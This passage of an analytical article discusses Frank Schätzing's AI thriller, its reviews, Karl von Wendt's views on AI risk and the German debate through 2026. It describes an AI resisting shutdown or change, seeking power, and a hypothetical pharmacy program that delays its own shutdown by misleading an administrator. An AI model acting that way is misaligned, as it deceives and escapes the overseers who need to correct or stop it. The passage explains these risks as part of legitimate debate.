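This makes his optimism harder to defend. If society always adapts late, it will presumably be late with self-improving AI too, and he had told *Stern* that an AI disaster might be final. He could reply that safety depends on a few good programmers, who can work faster than society adapts, but they would still need employers who give them the time.

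### Where he is more hopeful than his novel

PU-453 has the medicine and machine labour that Schätzing told Telekom he hoped for. But people there let algorithms choose for them instead of using their freedom to look after one another. In the interview, Schätzing assumes that people will keep deciding for themselves how to spend their time.

BRF announced that Schätzing was predicting the end of humanity, but he makes no such prediction in his interviews. His publisher, Kiepenheuer & Witsch, more cautiously calls the novel a "scenario" of a technology that could dramatically improve our lives or destroy us all.

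Schätzing could consistently expect a good outcome from AI, write a novel about a bad one and favour state supervision. A thriller doesn't have to depict the likeliest scenario, and even if he put the chance of disaster at only one in twenty, a risk of losing everything would justify precautions. He never gave a figure, so readers can't tell how worried he is.

### lit.COLOGNE 2019 and afterwards

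In 2019 Schätzing discussed AI with Miriam Meckel, publisher of the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche*, at lit.COLOGNE, a literary festival in his home city. According to a description on the book site LoveReading, they were to discuss what AI would mean for jobs and society, whether it would extend or restrict people's abilities, and whether it would complement people or one day replace them. The description doesn't include his answers.

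The description begins with a caterpillar, which needs a few weeks to become a butterfly, followed by the question of how long AI will need before it can make decisions that people thought were theirs alone. If Schätzing had this image in mind when he chose his title, the butterfly would be the AI. But a publicist may have come up with the image as a play on the title.

Schätzing seems to have said little in public about AI in recent years. His book *Space Boy*, which taz reviewed in December 2025, is about David Bowie. His main statements on AI therefore date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they can't show what he thinks of current AI systems.

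### Does the danger need self-awareness?

Schätzing told Telekom he was convinced that machines would develop self-awareness at some point, though moments later he called such a machine a "remote vision". According to Jaeger, one of the novel's deep philosophical problems is whether a machine, however intelligent, can be aware of itself, and Schätzing's answer is yes.

People use "self-awareness" for two different abilities, having a self-model and being conscious. A machine with a self-model has a picture of the world that includes itself. It has the information that it is a program running on certain computers and that certain people can change it. A conscious machine has experiences, and being switched off, for example, might feel like something to it.

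Engineers can test for a self-model by checking whether a machine correctly predicts what will happen to it, but they have no agreed test for consciousness. A machine that has learned from human writing will talk about feelings whether or not it has any.

Having a goal is different from having self-knowledge or being conscious. A machine has a goal if it chooses its actions according to whether they bring about a particular result. A chess program has the goal of winning, but it has no information about the computer it runs on and presumably no experiences. A machine could also have a lot of information about itself, and perhaps even be conscious, with no goal beyond answering the question it was given.

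Schätzing worries about a self-aware machine whose aims clash with ours. He says self-awareness would not necessarily be a bad thing if the machine's aims were compatible with ours. The danger comes from the clash, because a machine with hostile aims would be no safer if it were unconscious.

Karl von Wendt, a German thriller writer with a doctorate in AI, discusses such a conflict in Heil and von Wendt's *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* (2024), an interview in a journal of technology assessment. He argues that it becomes almost inevitable if a machine pursues some goal and can plan with a model of the world that includes itself. The machine then has the same reason as Ares to avoid being switched off or changed, and more power and influence would also help it with almost any goal.

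Suppose a program keeps a hospital pharmacy stocked. Its model of the hospital includes its own role in placing orders and predicts that an administrator will shut it down on Friday. The shelves will be fuller on Saturday if the program is still running, so it ranks plans that delay the shutdown above plans that don't, even though it doesn't mind being shut down. Its goal gives it no reason to reject a plan that delays the shutdown by misleading the administrator.

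The danger therefore requires a goal, the ability to plan and a self-model, but not consciousness. The self-awareness Schätzing speaks of is one of these requirements if he means a self-model, but not if he means consciousness, which is how Jaeger reads him.

Consciousness could still make matters worse, because a machine that enjoyed existing might want to survive for its own sake, whatever its instructions. But a machine can also acquire the wrong goal without being conscious. Von Wendt compares the problem to having a house built. The client struggles to explain exactly what they want, the builder would like to do less work for the same money, and the faults may not show for years. He expects these problems to be harder with an AI, because people understand AI less well than they understand builders and cannot sue it.

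Consciousness may be the wrong warning sign to watch for. Nordvisk's engineers could have been convinced that Ares felt nothing and still have missed what it was planning. Whether Ares is conscious matters more for the moral question of whether switching it off would wrong it.

### The reviews

The trade magazine buchreport (2018) listed the novel as Germany's best-selling book in the second week of May. BRF, DW and Jaeger do not respond to one another. None of them disputes that AI could be dangerous, but they differ on how good the book is.

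Biggi Müller's book tip for BRF is the warmest of the three. Müller admits that the theme is not new and names Arthur C. Clarke and Karl Olsberg, von Wendt's pen name, among the writers who used it earlier. She credits Schätzing with packing every facet of AI research into one thriller. The tip mostly retells the plot and came with a prize draw for two copies, so it is more a recommendation than a critical review.

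DW stresses that the novel often stays close to real research. Engineers around the world were experimenting with insects and miniature robots when it came out. Schätzing also provides a bibliography, but according to DW all the works in it portray AI that has gone haywire, so readers who consult them will find many reasons to worry about AI and few counterarguments.

Realistic details do not make the novel's whole plot likely. A laboratory can build a robot the size of a dragonfly, but that does not make a computer more likely to turn against humanity. DW's praise applies to the insect weapons, and Schätzing still has to defend the revolt with an argument about the machine's goals.

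Jaeger wrote the longest and most mixed review. He calls the plot far-fetched and the story of the genius and the villains lacklustre. He finds the language long-winded and the descriptions of scenery irritating. He also objects to the gates on grounds of physics. He compares the book with Dan Brown's *Origin*, which also has a brilliant computer scientist as its pioneer, and with Michael Crichton's *Prey* and Dave Eggers's *The Circle*.

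He nevertheless thinks Schätzing has understood how technology is changing the world. Change comes so fast that people can only react to it, as Luther does when he walks into another world without noticing. Several technical revolutions are happening at once and reinforce one another, so AI becomes a weapon when people combine it with genetic engineering. The consequences also spread far, as when research in California ends up killing soldiers in South Sudan. Jaeger points out that distant regions affect Europe and North America in the same way.

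Despite his complaints, Jaeger finds the novel suspenseful and well worth reading because it shakes people up. He welcomes anything that makes the public aware of how dramatically technology is advancing. That standard is too generous, since a false alarm would also shake people up. The novel deserves credit as a warning only if there is something to warn about. As evidence that there is, Jaeger cites similar warnings from scientists and entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk and Bill Gates.

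### Von Wendt and the argument about motives

Von Wendt argues in his own name that AI is dangerous. He received his doctorate in 1988, founded several companies connected with AI and runs a blog about its risks. The subtitle of his novel *Virtua* means "AI – control is an illusion", but he says he wrote the book mainly to entertain, not to predict the future. He gives his view of the real problem in an afterword.

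He is much less hopeful than Schätzing about programming a machine to serve people. He argues that nobody knows how to describe a goal so that it is really good for us and leaves no loopholes, and that no solution is in sight. He also thinks that an AI could escape control without being better than people at everything. An AI that couldn't fry an egg could still be dangerous if it could plan ahead and was exceptionally good at manipulating people or technical systems. Schätzing's Ares is far more capable than an AI would have to be to pose this danger.

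Von Wendt would stop work on general AIs, which can tackle almost any problem, until people know how to control them. He would put the money into specialised systems instead. His favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has helped medical research. People could misuse it to develop biological weapons, but he sees no danger that it will ever pursue plans of its own. If he is right that specialised systems could solve almost all scientific and social problems, they could provide the therapies Schätzing hopes for, and nobody would need to build the kind of machine Schätzing fears to get them.

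Companies have not taken this course because, as von Wendt explains, one AI that does nearly everything is more practical than a hundred that each do one thing, and it looks more profitable. In 2024 he could still say that systems such as GPT-4 did not make and pursue long-term plans, but the leading models of 2026 work as agents that carry out long, multi-step tasks by themselves.

His interviewer, Reinhard Heil, confronted him with two objections. The AI researcher Yann LeCun regards the risk mostly as wild speculation based on dubious studies. The German commentator Sascha Lobo argues that AI companies like to talk about speculative future dangers because this distracts people from the present ones.

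Lobo's objection weakens Jaeger's appeal to entrepreneurs. Von Wendt accepts part of it. He understands why people distrust Musk or Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who are helping to create the danger they describe. But he notes that more than 200 well-known scientists signed a similar warning in May 2023, and he would rather discuss their arguments than their motives. He is right, because a suspicious motive is a reason to trust someone's word less, and the case of the pharmacy program doesn't depend on that kind of trust.

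### The German discussion in 2026

Germans were still having much the same argument eight years after the novel appeared. In September 2026, the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Weltuntergang durch KI* (2026) contrasted thinkers who warn of a total loss of control with others who consider this science fiction. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* (2026) reports that guests on the television talk show *Markus Lanz* disputed a month later whether AI was already superintelligent. In *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat rufen*, Ewald (2026) reports that Lobo said Gates's warning of up to a billion deaths had almost made him retch.

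In November the public broadcaster ARD showed a documentary in which leading computer scientists discussed the possible extinction of civilisation. The Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Nobelpreisträger über KI* (2026) called it perhaps the most important television documentary of the year. The film's question was whether AI would be humanity's "last invention", the phrase from I. J. Good that Schätzing had used in his epigraph.
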